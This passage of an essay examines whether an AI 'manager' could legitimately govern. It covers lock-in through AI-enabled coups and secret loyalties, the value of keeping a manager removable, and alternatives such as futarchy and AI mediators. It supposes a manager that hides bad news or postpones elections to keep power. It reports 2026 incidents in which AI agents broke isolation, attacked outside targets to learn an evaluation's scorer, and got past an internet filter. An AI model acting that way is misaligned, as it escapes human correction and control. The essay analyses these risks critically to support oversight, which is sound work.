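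Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, replies that opacity alone does not make a government illegitimate. In his view, opaque government is illegitimate because it leads rulers to commit further wrongs, by breaching their obligations to the public or violating people's rights. But an algorithm doesn't seem to have obligations in the way a human ruler does. A minister who refuses to explain a decision wrongs the people she owes an explanation, whereas an algorithm may be more like a river that floods their homes, which wrongs no one. Volkov concludes that the usual standards apply to algorithms with less force, and that critics of algocracy need new grounds for calling it illegitimate.

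An algorithm's power may need to be justified, unlike a river's, because people choose to install the algorithm. If a minister owes citizens reasons for her decisions, she still owes them when she hands those decisions to a system that has no duties. Abiri's *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) recounts the philosopher Seth Lazar's argument that those who design and deploy such systems owe the public enough explanation to judge whether the power over them is legitimate. This reasoning works best while human officials remain in charge. If the people who installed the manager had died long ago and nobody living could turn it off, it would be less clear who had wronged the citizens.

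In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Lazar (2024) examines the power of systems that mediate between people, such as social media feeds and search engines. He thinks this power can be justified if it serves good ends, follows legitimate procedures and belongs to people with the authority to use it. Suppose a social media company hides false medical advice. Protecting health may be a good end, and the company may apply its rules consistently and hear appeals, but it still has to explain why a private company should decide what millions of people read about medicine.

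An AI manager could fail any of these tests while passing the others. Better results would help show that it served good ends, and more explanation and a right of appeal would improve its procedures, but neither would show who had authorised it. Even if Volkov is right about opacity, an AI manager could therefore still lack legitimacy.

### Rulers whom the ruled can't understand

Rost argues that theories of government share an unstated assumption that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds, which he calls cognitive comparability. Citizens can't judge public reasons they can't follow, or challenge an abuse of power they can't recognise. Even Raz's theory, which doesn't require citizens to follow an expert's reasoning, requires them to be able to assess the expert's record.

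Governments already give power to unelected experts, such as central bankers. Most voters can't check a central bank's models, but economists outside the bank can, and parliament can change the bank's powers. Rost imagines a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, with authority over a limited set of problems. The AI would understand its supervisors much better than they understood it.

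Rost tests this arrangement for legitimacy, accountability, correctability, freedom from domination, limits on its scope, and resilience under stress. It fails in four ways. He thinks better institutions could deal with two of these, by limiting the AI's scope and making the arrangement more resilient. The other two are that citizens could not understand the AI's reasons and that they would remain permanently under the power of something far more capable than they are. He thinks these call for new political theory, because no institution we know how to design would fix them.

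He also argues that checks on government would begin to fail together. Suppose a court, an auditor and a parliamentary committee each miss 10% of serious abuses. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only one abuse in a thousand. But if all three rely on the AI to explain its own decisions, one misleading explanation could cause them all to miss the same abuse, and together they could miss almost 10%. Adding a fourth body that relied on the same explanation would hardly help.

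Rost's argument is strongest where citizens can't check a decision even after the AI has made it. Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. In the earlier example of ploughs and clocks, anyone who could multiply and add could use the shadow prices to confirm that no plan was worth more than 24. A superintelligent manager could supply similar proofs for other calculations. It could not prove a forecast of how a school reform would affect children in thirty years, or prove that it had found the right balance between babies and cancer patients.

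Citizens might also use other AI systems to check the manager. Rost notes that weaker supervisors can partly oversee stronger systems. But people would need a reason to trust the checker, and it might share the manager's errors if the same company built both or trained them on the same data. His argument also applies less to a manager that is somewhat better than human officials, since outside experts could still follow much of its reasoning.

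### What people would accept

In a 2021 survey by IE University in Spain, 51% of Europeans supported reducing the number of national MPs and giving those seats to an AI system with access to their data. Support was 66% in Spain, but 69% of people in the UK were opposed. The survey predates ChatGPT, so opinions may have changed a lot since. The proposal also covered only some seats, not the whole government, and support for it may have reflected dislike of politicians as much as confidence in AI.

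In 2020, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich reported an online experiment in which 572 people assessed different ways of making decisions in the European Union. Participants generally saw decisions by an AI system alone as illegitimate. When elected institutions and AI decided together, participants thought the process and results were about as legitimate as under the existing system, but they still considered the existing system more democratic. Whether people see AI decision-making as legitimate therefore seems to depend partly on whether elected people stay involved.

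Few real elections have tested support for AI rule. *Synthetic political actors*, a 2026 study, examines ten AI-driven candidates and parties, several of which present AI as a way to listen to more voters. In the UK's 2024 general election, a businessman stood under the name AI Steve and promised to let constituents shape his policies through an AI system. He got 179 votes. This result is weak evidence against AI rule, because most independent candidates get few votes and a human would have taken the seat.

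Even overwhelming support would not prove that an AI manager had the right to rule. "Legitimacy" has two meanings. In the sociological sense, which Abiri uses, a government is legitimate if the people under it widely believe that its power is rightful. In the moral sense, it is legitimate if its power is in fact rightful. Many people once believed that kings ruled by divine right, which made those kings legitimate in the sociological sense but not necessarily in the moral one. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) criticises writers on automated decisions for using the word without engaging with political philosophy.

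Acceptance still has practical value. Abiri cites research by Tom Tyler showing that people are more willing to accept decisions, even unfavourable ones, when the authorities explain them and seem neutral and respectful. A manager that people refused to obey would need more force to achieve the same results. Abiri therefore recommends that recognised public institutions make the rules for AI systems, and that people receive reasons in a familiar form and can get an impartial review.

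Providing useful services doesn't guarantee acceptance. Abiri notes that social media platforms made it much easier for people to publish and organise, yet many users came to resent the power of a few companies over public speech. An AI manager, by contrast, could influence what people wanted and so make them content with its rule. High approval would then be weak evidence that it deserved to govern.

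### Whether a vote would settle the matter

A referendum would be better evidence of consent than a survey, because voters would know their votes had consequences. Some researchers propose giving AI systems public backing by collecting people's moral judgements. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* discusses this approach, including the Moral Machine, a website that asked people whom a driverless car should save in a crash. The paper notes that even if everyone affected took part, the method would be inefficient but look democratic. However, someone who answers questions about car crashes hasn't agreed to let a machine govern her, or chosen how it will combine her answers with everyone else's.

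The conditions of a referendum matter too. In 1852, about 97% of French voters approved restoring the empire under Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte, according to the official count. He had seized power the year before, arrested opponents and restricted the press. A vote on an AI manager would be suspect for similar reasons if the manager's developers controlled what voters could learn about it, or if the country already depended on the system so heavily that nobody could offer a serious alternative.

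A fair vote would give the manager a strong claim to govern for a while. The losing side would have to accept the result, as in an ordinary election. But part of the reason to accept defeat in an election is the chance to win the next one. A vote to install the manager permanently would remove that chance and bind people who had never voted.

Suppose 60% of voters approve the manager, and each year 1.5% of the original electorate dies and the same number of young people reach voting age. After thirty years, 45% of the electorate will have had no say in the decision. If supporters and opponents die at the same rate, those who voted for the manager will make up 33% of the electorate. Thomas Jefferson made a similar argument in 1789. He used mortality tables to calculate that most of the adults alive at any time would be dead within about nineteen years, and he proposed that constitutions and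 laws should expire after that period.

Constitutions also bind later generations, as defenders of a permanent manager can point out, but most constitutional rules can be changed, even if the process is difficult. Germany's constitution forbids amendments that would abolish democracy, but it does so to protect voters' power to choose governments, which a permanent manager would take away. Christiano argues that a majority has no authority to deprive others of an equal say, because its own authority comes from treating everyone as equals. The same reasoning would apply to people who are too young to vote or not yet born.

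An instrumentalist such as Arneson could still favour a permanent manager if it were certain to govern better forever. No voter today could know that, and the harm an irreversible mistake could do would be a strong reason to keep the choice open. A referendum could instead give the manager a five-year term, after which its powers would end unless voters renewed them. The manager would then have roughly as good a claim to govern as an elected party, as long as voters could get independent information about its record and another government could take over.

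## How a society could become unable to change its manager

A five-year term protects voters only if they can still replace the manager when it ends. Lock-in means that a society's rulers, values or institutions have become very hard to change. The law may still promise a choice after lock-in, much as the Soviet constitution gave every republic the right to leave.

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill worries that a society could lock in its values as well as its rulers. He argues that the abolition of slavery was not inevitable. If an eighteenth-century empire had been able to make its values permanent, those values might have included the acceptance of slavery. People today probably hold some views that later generations would find just as shocking, but nobody can be sure which.

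An AI manager could become permanent by at least four routes, which depend on different assumptions.

### Goals that can be copied exactly

Human regimes change partly because their leaders die. Stalin's successor, Khrushchev, denounced him within three years of his death. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could remove this source of change. They think an institution run by AI could pursue the same goals for millions of years, if three things were true:

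1. People or AI systems could store a detailed set of goals digitally without losing anything.
2. AI systems as capable as people could carry out the goals, so no human successor could abandon them.
3. No rival was strong enough to overthrow the institution.

The first premise is the easiest to believe. Suppose each copy of a record has a 1% chance per year of an error in a particular character, and the errors are independent. With nine copies, the chance that most have that character wrong after a year is about one in 80 million. A yearly check that changes each character to match the majority could therefore correct almost every error.

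However, an exact record of a goal doesn't determine how to apply it. A manager instructed in 2030 to protect family life might later have to decide whether a household of one person and three AI companions is a family. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a possible solution in *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*. Officials could keep a copy of the original AI system and reload it to check that later systems still served the original goals. The essay compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton, rather than the Supreme Court, what the US Constitution means. But the reloaded system would have no information about events since 2030 until someone briefed it, and whoever did so could influence its answer.

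The third premise is the weakest. A country with fixed goals might lose a war to countries that could adapt, or fall behind them in trade. Such a country would be safe only if its manager governed the whole world or its neighbours left it alone. Before Finnveden and his co-authors published their paper, Holden Karnofsky had named lock-in as a weak point in his own case that this could be the most important century in history, and had called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*.

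Most of these doubts concern very long periods, but a manager that kept the same goals for even sixty years would outlast most of the adults who installed it.

### When the state no longer needs its people

The second route doesn't require a fixed goal or a plot. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that societies serve people for two reasons. People deliberately influence them by voting, protesting and choosing what to buy. Governments and firms also depend on people's work, which gives them a reason to keep people healthy, educated and fairly content. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour. The second reason is easy to overlook because every society so far has depended on people's work.

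Suppose human work produces 60% of a country's output. A general strike would stop most of the economy, and the government would have to negotiate. If people produced only 3% and AI systems produced the rest, an AI manager could wait for the strikers to give up. It would also need fewer human soldiers and police, who can refuse to fire on a crowd.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, whose governments live mainly on oil or similar revenue. Such governments depend less on taxpayers and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies might treat its citizens the same way.

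Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing those companies to pay everyone an income would move the problem from the economy to the state. Suppose Lena used to pay £10,000 a year in tax, but now pays no tax and receives £30,000 a year from the government. She can no longer put pressure on the state by withholding tax, and it can now threaten to stop her payments. An AI manager could therefore make her richer and distribute income more equally while making its own position safer. Its well-being figures would rise throughout, so people could not use them to detect their loss of power.

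This argument assumes that AI will replace most human work, that governments treat people well largely because they need them, and that people won't stop the process in time. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons for the last assumption. A firm that keeps human managers may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps human soldiers may fear a neighbour that has automated its army.

The second assumption is the most doubtful. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that human officials and soldiers still uphold elections, and that Norway still needs its workers, so neither example shows what would happen if a state needed hardly anyone.

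The first assumption is uncertain too. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, observes that these scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while people still did half the work, they would keep much of their leverage. Governments could watch for a gradual loss of leverage by tracking labour's share of income and the share of major decisions that AI systems make, as Kulveit and colleagues recommend.

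### Capture by a small group

In August 1991, hardline Soviet officials tried to seize power in Moscow. Their commandos refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. In Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could remove this obstacle, even in established democracies. The most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. Three things would help them:

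- They could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them.
- They could build secret loyalties into AI systems that other people used.
- They could keep the most capable systems for planning, weapons development and hacking to themselves.

A summary of *AI-enabled coups* points out that even dictators now need other people to fight and to run the government. An AI manager would already do much of the work of running the government. Plotters who captured it would control the budget, the tax system and perhaps the police, rather than the single ministry they might capture today. If AI also centralises business decisions, as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect, fewer independent organisations could resist.

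A secret loyalty would be especially hard to deal with. A developer might train the manager to govern well but also to obey one executive in an emergency. The manager could win two elections and pass every audit before the executive used this power, and by then the country might have no other way to run its services.

*AI-enabled coups*, by Davidson and colleagues, assumes that AI will surpass the best human experts in the skills needed to seize power, and that a small group could control such systems while others had nothing comparable. Its weakest premise is that the AI would obey the plotters. A reader commenting on the paper noted that they would have to trust the AI to take power on their behalf, and could not easily use people to keep it under control. That risk might deter a cautious plotter, but the public would be little better off if the AI kept power for itself, since it would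 be just as hard to remove.

### Opinions that the manager spreads and then learns

A manager could also become permanent because people stopped wanting anything different. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) examines how this might happen when an AI system learns from the people it advises.

In one mathematical model, people privately gather evidence about an unknown quantity, such as how much harm a pesticide does. Each person tells the AI what she believes, and the AI combines all the answers and reports the result. People treat the result as independent evidence, although it already includes their views. They therefore count the same evidence twice and become more confident. They tell the AI their more confident beliefs, the AI includes these in its next report, and the cycle repeats.

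What happens next depends on the number of people and on two levels of trust. λ₁ is how much weight the AI gives each person's stated confidence, and λ₂ is how much weight people give the AI's. With full trust, λ is 1. Beliefs settle on the truth if

number of people × λ₁ × λ₂ ≤ 1.

Suppose there are 100 people and λ₁ is 0.2. If λ₂ is 0.04, the product is 0.8, and new evidence eventually corrects any early mistakes. If λ₂ is 0.06, the product is 1.2, and confidence in the mistakes grows faster than the evidence against them. The group then becomes certain of a wrong answer, though the theorem doesn't show how large the error will be. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, so a country of millions would not necessarily cross the threshold.

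The weakest premise is that nobody notices the double counting. People can also check facts elsewhere, and AI systems can learn things that don't come from human opinion. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge both and leave open how strongly these two factors would counteract the loop.

They also ran simulations in which 100 imaginary people discussed topics from an online debating forum and consulted an AI authority that could see everyone's views. On all four topics, the group ended up near one extreme. However, real people might not converge in the same way, because the same small language model played the authority and all the people, and the researchers told the people how much to trust the authority.

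Evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in a year of users' messages to ChatGPT models on a website with about 167,000 users. Variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards each of the three times the site introduced a new version. When the researchers followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures pointed towards a loss of variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

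The researchers call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain what caused the drops. People's messages could also contain a narrower range of ideas without their beliefs narrowing. An AI manager would have much more influence than a chatbot, though, because it could fund the schools and broadcasters that shape opinion and run the surveys that measure it.

### Whether power for the manager means less for everyone else

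All four routes leave an AI system, or the people behind it, with a great deal of power, but that doesn't necessarily leave everybody else with little. The Oxford philosopher Bales shows this in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* by distinguishing two kinds of power. Power over others is the ability to make them do what they otherwise wouldn't. Power to do things is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and one person can gain it without anyone else losing any. For example, a researcher who cures cancer becomes richer, and her patients can do more too.

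Bales describes two ways AI could disempower people besides domination, which he treats as illegitimate power over others. Incapacitation means people can no longer build good lives for themselves, and disenfranchisement means humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation. If Lena had a comfortable home, close friends and excellent health care in a country whose future no human could affect, she would be disenfranchised but not incapacitated.

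Bales thinks the most extreme outcomes depend on strong assumptions. AI systems would need goals that covered long periods and vast resources, and people would have to fail to control those goals. AI systems that wanted to control people for their labour would have to be strong enough to succeed but weak enough to benefit from human work. They might also do better by trading with people than by using force. Bales considers the existing arguments for these assumptions speculative and the overall question unsettled.

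Bales's analysis concerns AI systems that seek power and don't respect human flourishing. People would instead give an AI manager power from the start, along with a goal that covered a whole society for many years, so some of his assumptions would already hold. But that goal would be human well-being. If the developers got it right, incapacitation would be unlikely, but disenfranchisement would still follow if nobody could replace the manager.

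Even a manager with the right goal might resist replacement. Suppose it expects to raise well-being by 30 points a decade, and expects the party leading in the polls to raise it by 10. It would calculate that losing power for ten decades would leave well-being 200 points lower. A manager that cared only about well-being would have a reason to hide bad news before the election or postpone the vote. The manager would therefore also need to respect the limits of its authority, even when it calculated that exceeding them would help people.

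### Whether present systems stay within their authority

AI developers cannot yet count on this. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what its operators had authorised.

A more detailed case came from a cybersecurity evaluation that July. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had approved. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR concluded that they seemed to have done so mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. According to OpenAI's report, the attack ended on 13 July, and the company worked out on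 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

The UK's AI Security Institute found similar behaviour in a simulation, The Next Web reported in September. It tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra with the model's cybersecurity filters switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task. The figure for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 6.3%.

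On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.

These cases show that a system can break its limits to do better at a task, even when nobody has told it to seek power. A manager could do the same to reach a well-being target, but the cases don't show how often a future manager would. The two most detailed cases involved hacking tasks, the Institute had removed a safeguard, and developers may learn to train more obedient systems. Failures also get more attention than the many tasks that systems complete within their limits. None of these systems held office, so the cases provide no direct evidence of a system trying to stay in it.

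OpenAI could shelve one model and pause work on others, which is encouraging, but no country depended on GPT-6.1 Astra to pay its pensions or run its hospitals. A society that had given those jobs to an AI manager could not switch it off for a few weeks unless it had kept a replacement ready.

### What the power to reverse is worth

The ability to remove a manager has a value that can be calculated, at least in a simple case. Suppose a manager has an 80% chance of being good and adding 30 points of well-being every decade, compared with an ordinary human government. It has a 20% chance of being bad and subtracting 100 points every decade. If a society hands over power permanently, the expected result over ten decades is

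10 × (0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 100) = 40.

Now suppose the society pays 3 points a decade for courts, auditors and a government in waiting, and they remove a bad manager after its first decade. Human government then returns, and the cost of oversight ends. A good manager is worth 10 × 27 = 270, and a bad one costs 103. The expected result is

0.8 × 270 − 0.2 × 103 = 195.4.

Overseers could wrongly remove a good manager after its first decade, leaving the society with 27 points instead of 270. If they always catch bad managers but make this mistake with a fraction q of good ones, the expected result is 195.4 − 194.4q. This stays above 40, the value of a permanent handover, until they dismiss about four in five good managers (q ≈ 0.8).

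They could also miss bad managers, which would then stay for all ten decades:

| Arrangement | Expected points over ten decades |
|---|---|
| Permanent handover | 40 |
| Oversight without mistakes | 195 |
| Oversight that wrongly removes half of good managers | 98 |
| Oversight that misses half of bad managers | 103 |
| Oversight that never removes any manager | 10 |

If the overseers never removed a good manager, they would need to catch only about one bad manager in six to be worth their cost. But if the courts and auditors lost the power to remove anyone and society kept paying for them, it would do worse than if it had never paid for them. They could lose that power by any of the four routes.

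The result depends on the chance that the manager is bad. If that chance were below about 3%, a permanent handover would be better than even oversight without mistakes, because the society would avoid losing 3 points a decade to oversight. The calculation assumes that human government would work as well after the manager's removal as it had before the handover. If people had lost the necessary skills and each remaining decade was 20 points worse, the value of oversight without mistakes would fall from 195 to about 159, still far above 40.

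### When it helps to make things permanent

Lock-in isn't always harmful. A constitutional ban on torture is useful because a frightened majority can't easily repeal it. Elected governments can also make bad policies hard to change. The US Constitution prohibited Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808, and it didn't allow that clause to be amended before then. In 1890, Mississippi adopted a constitution that kept most Black citizens from voting, so the people it harmed most could not vote to change it. Effective federal protection of their voting rights came only in 1965.

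Democracy doesn't guarantee reversibility either, as a defender of an AI manager could point out. But Mississippi's rules eventually fell because people outside the state government had the power to overrule it. A permanent manager of a whole country might leave nobody with that power. A society can also place permanent limits on its rulers without making any ruler permanent. For example, it could forbid its manager ever to torture prisoners and still replace the manager every five years.

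The blogger Matthew Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog (2026), goes much further in defending a handover. He argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that people should eventually give most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that think carefully about philosophy and change their values as they learn, but only once those systems are aligned, coherent and well tested. Forethought published the essay as a personal guest post, not as the organisation's own position.

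In an interview with Forethought, Adelstein also called locking in today's human values a potential catastrophe on a cosmic scale, and thought a future that nobody steered would be barely better. He discussed several forms a handover could take, from elected AI representatives to political rights for digital minds. In his follow-up, Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?*, he gives "maybe 60% odds" that people could in principle build AI systems able to find the right answers to important moral questions. He thinks such systems would probably get closer to the right answers than people would, even if they didn't find them.

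This is the fourth degree of delegation, in which the system chooses its own goal. It would address MacAskill's worry about frozen values, because the AI systems could correct moral mistakes that people had failed to notice. But if people could not take back control, they would still be unable to replace the system, even if its values kept changing.

A reader on Forethought's website asked how anyone could know that an AI system was capable of moral reasoning. Adelstein replied that his proposal applies only if people have guarantees of this. That condition is very demanding, because permanent rule was better in the calculation above only if the chance of a bad manager was below about 3%, and philosophers don't agree on the answers that a test of moral judgement would need.

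Another reader objected that the companies or states controlling the AI systems could use a handover to capture every institution in society. Adelstein answered that systems they controlled presumably wouldn't be virtuous, and that if states did make them virtuous, it wasn't clear why letting the systems decide would be bad. The reader replied that a company could make a system virtuous to encourage a handover and then seize control of it. This reply is strong because testing the system beforehand would not show what its makers might do to it afterwards. The reader also claimed that capture would eventually become almost certain. That is true if the risk stays constant, since a 1% annual risk amounts to 63% over a century. But if the risk were 10% in the first decade and halved every decade after that, the total would never reach 20%.

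A third reader doubted that anyone has the data needed to work out a compromise between billions of people's values. People kept explaining this reader's vote for Brexit, and they were always wrong. Another, more sympathetic reader pointed out that most people already have little political power and might have more freedom in their own lives under a benevolent ruler. In Bales's terms, they could be disenfranchised without being incapacitated.

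Adelstein could object that a reversible handover would let voters reject moral truths they disliked. Slaveholding voters, for example, would probably have dismissed an AI manager that freed the people they had enslaved. This is a real disadvantage of letting voters decide. But a permanent handover would also stop people from removing a manager that was mistaken or secretly loyal to someone, and they might not be able to tell whether theirs was until it had governed them for years.

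## Ways to use AI in government without one system in charge

A society could use AI to forecast, negotiate and handle paperwork without giving one system control of policy. Several proposals are meant to keep much of the benefit while dividing the power. They address different weaknesses of a single AI manager, so a country could combine them.

### Voting on goals and betting on policies

In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2007) proposes a form of government he calls futarchy. Elected representatives would define national welfare and oversee its measurement. A proposed policy would become law if prices in a betting market clearly indicated that it would raise measured welfare. AI systems could trade in the market but couldn't enact policies, and their owners would lose money when the systems' bets were wrong.

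Suppose parliament scores welfare from 0 to 1, based on income, health and life satisfaction over the next ten years, and somebody proposes free childcare for two-year-olds. Two markets open, both trading a contract that pays £1 times the final score. The first market cancels its trades if the proposal fails, so its price estimates welfare with the policy. The second cancels its trades if the proposal passes, so its price estimates welfare without it.

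Both prices start at 60p. Rosa has studied a similar scheme in one city and expects a score of 0.63 with free childcare. She buys 100,000 contracts in the first market for an average of 61p, which raises the price to 62p. If the proposal fails, she gets her £61,000 back. If it passes, she makes £2,000 if the score is 0.63 and loses £3,000 if it is 0.58.

Under one rule Hanson suggests, the two prices would have to differ by at least twice the usual gap between buying and selling prices for two weeks running. If that gap is half a penny, a difference of 2p is enough. The proposal could still be blocked by a third market, which estimates welfare as parliament will define it in a year's time. If traders think parliament has forgotten something important, such as the time children spend with their parents, they can bet that it will correct the measure and that the proposal will then look harmful.

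Futarchy mainly addresses the problem of scattered knowledge, because Rosa can profit from what she knows without having to convince an official. Hanson cites evidence that betting markets beat major opinion polls in 451 of 596 comparisons for US presidential elections. They also beat Hewlett-Packard's official printer sales forecasts six times out of eight. But those markets didn't determine the election results or printer sales they were forecasting.

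Hanson accepts that the measure of welfare would still be open to Goodhart's law. He replies that companies manage to use imperfect measures of performance, and that any government that learns from such measures has the same problem. However, a company's directors can ignore a misleading sales figure, whereas futarchy would enact a policy based on a misleading measure unless a court or the veto market stopped it. To protect rights, Hanson would either count violations heavily against welfare or let courts reject policies that broke a constitution. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) adds that a handful of people might decide how to set up each market and which values to build into it, even if voters routinely approved their choices.

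### When the prices mislead

Futarchy also needs prices that show what a policy would cause. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the blogger Dynomight argues that prices show only what would probably be true if the policy passed, whether or not the policy caused it.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson discusses an experiment based on one of Dynomight's examples. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. Traders bet on each coin, and the organiser flips the one with the higher price and cancels the bets on the other. Before the market closes, everyone learns whether coin B always lands heads or always lands tails.

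Coin A was the better choice at the start, but traders bid coin B's price far above coin A's. They knew that the organiser would flip coin B only if it turned out to be the kind that always lands heads, and that they would otherwise get their money back.

Hanson agrees that the price is misleading here, but thinks governments can avoid the problem. It arises when new information appears after traders set prices but before somebody decides. The government could decide as soon as the prices are set, or let people bet on waiting as a separate option.

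This deals with information that arrives late, but a decision can also reveal what other traders already know. Suppose a bank rescue would help in a crisis but do little otherwise. If traders expect the market to approve it only when well-informed people see a crisis coming, they may predict low welfare after approval even though the rescue would help. A trader could also deliberately mislead the market. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites a proof by Othman and Sandholm that, in some decision markets, a fully informed trader can profit by getting a worse option chosen.

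The best field trial so far is small. In 2025 the blockchain network Optimism had a betting market and its usual grants council each choose five of the same 22 projects for funding, with the aim of increasing the value of assets deposited on its networks over 84 days. According to Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*, deposits in the market's choices grew by about $32.5 million more than those in the council's. Most of the difference came from one project, which the council had ranked sixth, one point behind fifth. The market picked the two best performers but also the worst.

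The 430 forecasters used play money, and their predictions were about $200 million too high in total. A council member also objected that the council had received little more than a list of names. Optimism's follow-up, *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis*, suggests that the growth reflected how the projects had been doing before they received grants. The trial therefore shows that people can run such a market, but it barely tests whether the market chooses better policies.

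In *Futarchy in decentralized science*, Weidener and Shilina found that futarchy would have led to the same decision in every past case they examined at a research-funding organisation. But they estimated the outcomes themselves instead of running markets, and they already knew how the votes had gone.

### Many centres of decision

Futarchy can still impose one policy on a whole country. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied polycentric governance, in which many independent authorities make decisions under some shared rules. Their areas can overlap, so a family might deal with a town council for housing, a regional board for hospitals and a river authority for water.

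In the 1970s Ostrom and her colleagues compared police forces in American cities and found that the best size depended on the task. In similar neighbourhoods, small and medium-sized forces generally provided better service than large ones, but specialised work such as running a crime laboratory suited a larger scale.

In a polycentric country, each authority could use its own AI system with a goal set by the people it serves. If one region's system closed too many maternity wards, comparing its results with its neighbours' would help expose the mistake, and the neighbours would still have people who knew how to run services differently.

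But a system that serves one region may ignore harm to other regions, such as pollution from a factory upstream of them. The regions could negotiate, or a river authority covering both could charge for pollution, much as shadow prices let separate workshops share a supply of steel. Ostrom found fisheries and irrigation systems whose users had managed such problems for generations by making their own rules and watching each other. Most involved far fewer people than a modern country, so they are weaker evidence about national problems.

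Rich regions could also afford better services than poor ones. To share the benefits fairly, some central body would need the power to tax all the regions, even if it left most other decisions to them.

### AI systems that buy on people's behalf

Oliver Klingefjord and Joe Edelman of the Meaning Alignment Institute would divide power among competing companies instead. They think companies are often paid for the wrong thing, such as hours of work or time spent on an app, because measuring the real benefit for millions of customers costs too much. They propose AI intermediaries that people could choose to join. Each would negotiate for a large group of customers, assess how much a service had helped them, and pay the supplier accordingly.

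Suppose two apps teach languages. App A is entertaining but slow, while app B works quickly and then loses its customers.

| | Months a learner stays | Share who learn the language | Income per learner at £10 a month | Income per learner at £200 per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App A | 12 | 10% | £120 | £20 |
| App B | 4 | 50% | £40 | £100 |

Subscriptions reward app A, while payment by results rewards app B. Suppliers paid by results would still compete to find better methods, and no central planner would have to know which methods worked.

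A language test is easy to mark, but *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes that intermediaries pay for people's flourishing, judged by each person's own values. It leaves open how to measure flourishing and who should bear the risk when results take years. The Cosmos Institute objects that the system would use its own approximation of each customer's idea of a good life. Customers would then be choosing between intermediaries' rival theories of what is good for them, and the Institute doubts that this is better than choosing between rival products.

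People already make such choices when they pick a school, a therapist or a church, so the objection doesn't rule the idea out. It is more serious if customers can't tell what theory an intermediary uses, or if the intermediary can change what customers want. Customers would need to be able to inspect the intermediary's reasons and leave easily.

They would also need real alternatives. *Flattening Supply Chains* (2025) models supply chains with a single intermediary and finds that the intermediary keeps all the welfare gains it creates. Competition among intermediaries may not be enough. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) shows that sellers may change their prices in ways that offset what buyers gain from better recommendations. Intermediaries would also do little for people with hardly any money, so a government would still have to redistribute income.

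### An AI mediator

AI can also help people decide for themselves. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a system they called the Habermas Machine. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that people could reach agreement by exchanging reasons under fair conditions. More than 5,000 people in the UK took part in the experiments, usually in groups of about five:

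1. Each person wrote an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafted several statements meant to express the group's shared view.
3. A second model predicted how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combined the predictions to pick one.
4. The participants criticised the chosen draft, and the system used their comments to write a new one.

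The participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Outside judges also rated the machine's statements clearer and fairer. The human mediators were ordinary participants with a financial incentive to do well, so the result doesn't show that the machine could outperform a professional mediator.

After the discussion, agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average. In an evenly split group of 100, that is like four people changing sides. Groups that only read each other's opinions didn't converge in this way. The revised statements also gave critics in the minority more weight than their numbers alone would have. The team got similar results in an online citizens' assembly with about 200 people chosen to resemble the UK population.

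A mediator like this could make it practical for thousands of people to discuss a policy, which would partly answer the objection that citizens lose their say under an AI manager. But agreement doesn't make a policy right, and the system didn't check whether people's claims were true. Groups may also prefer a statement because it is vague. Whoever chose the questions and decided what to do with the answers would still have most of the power.

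Later projects have involved more people. In early 2025 the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky, asked residents for ideas about its next 25 years and used AI tools to summarise the answers. Nearly 8,000 people took part, and more than 2,000 of their roughly 4,000 ideas had at least 80% agreement. The participants were volunteers, though, and voting on each idea separately didn't show which ideas people would give up to pay for others.

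Pournaras and colleagues describe other tools that check facts, find contradictions and help people turn everyday experience into arguments that officials will recognise. They warn that these tools can introduce bias or false information.

### Time limits and human decisions

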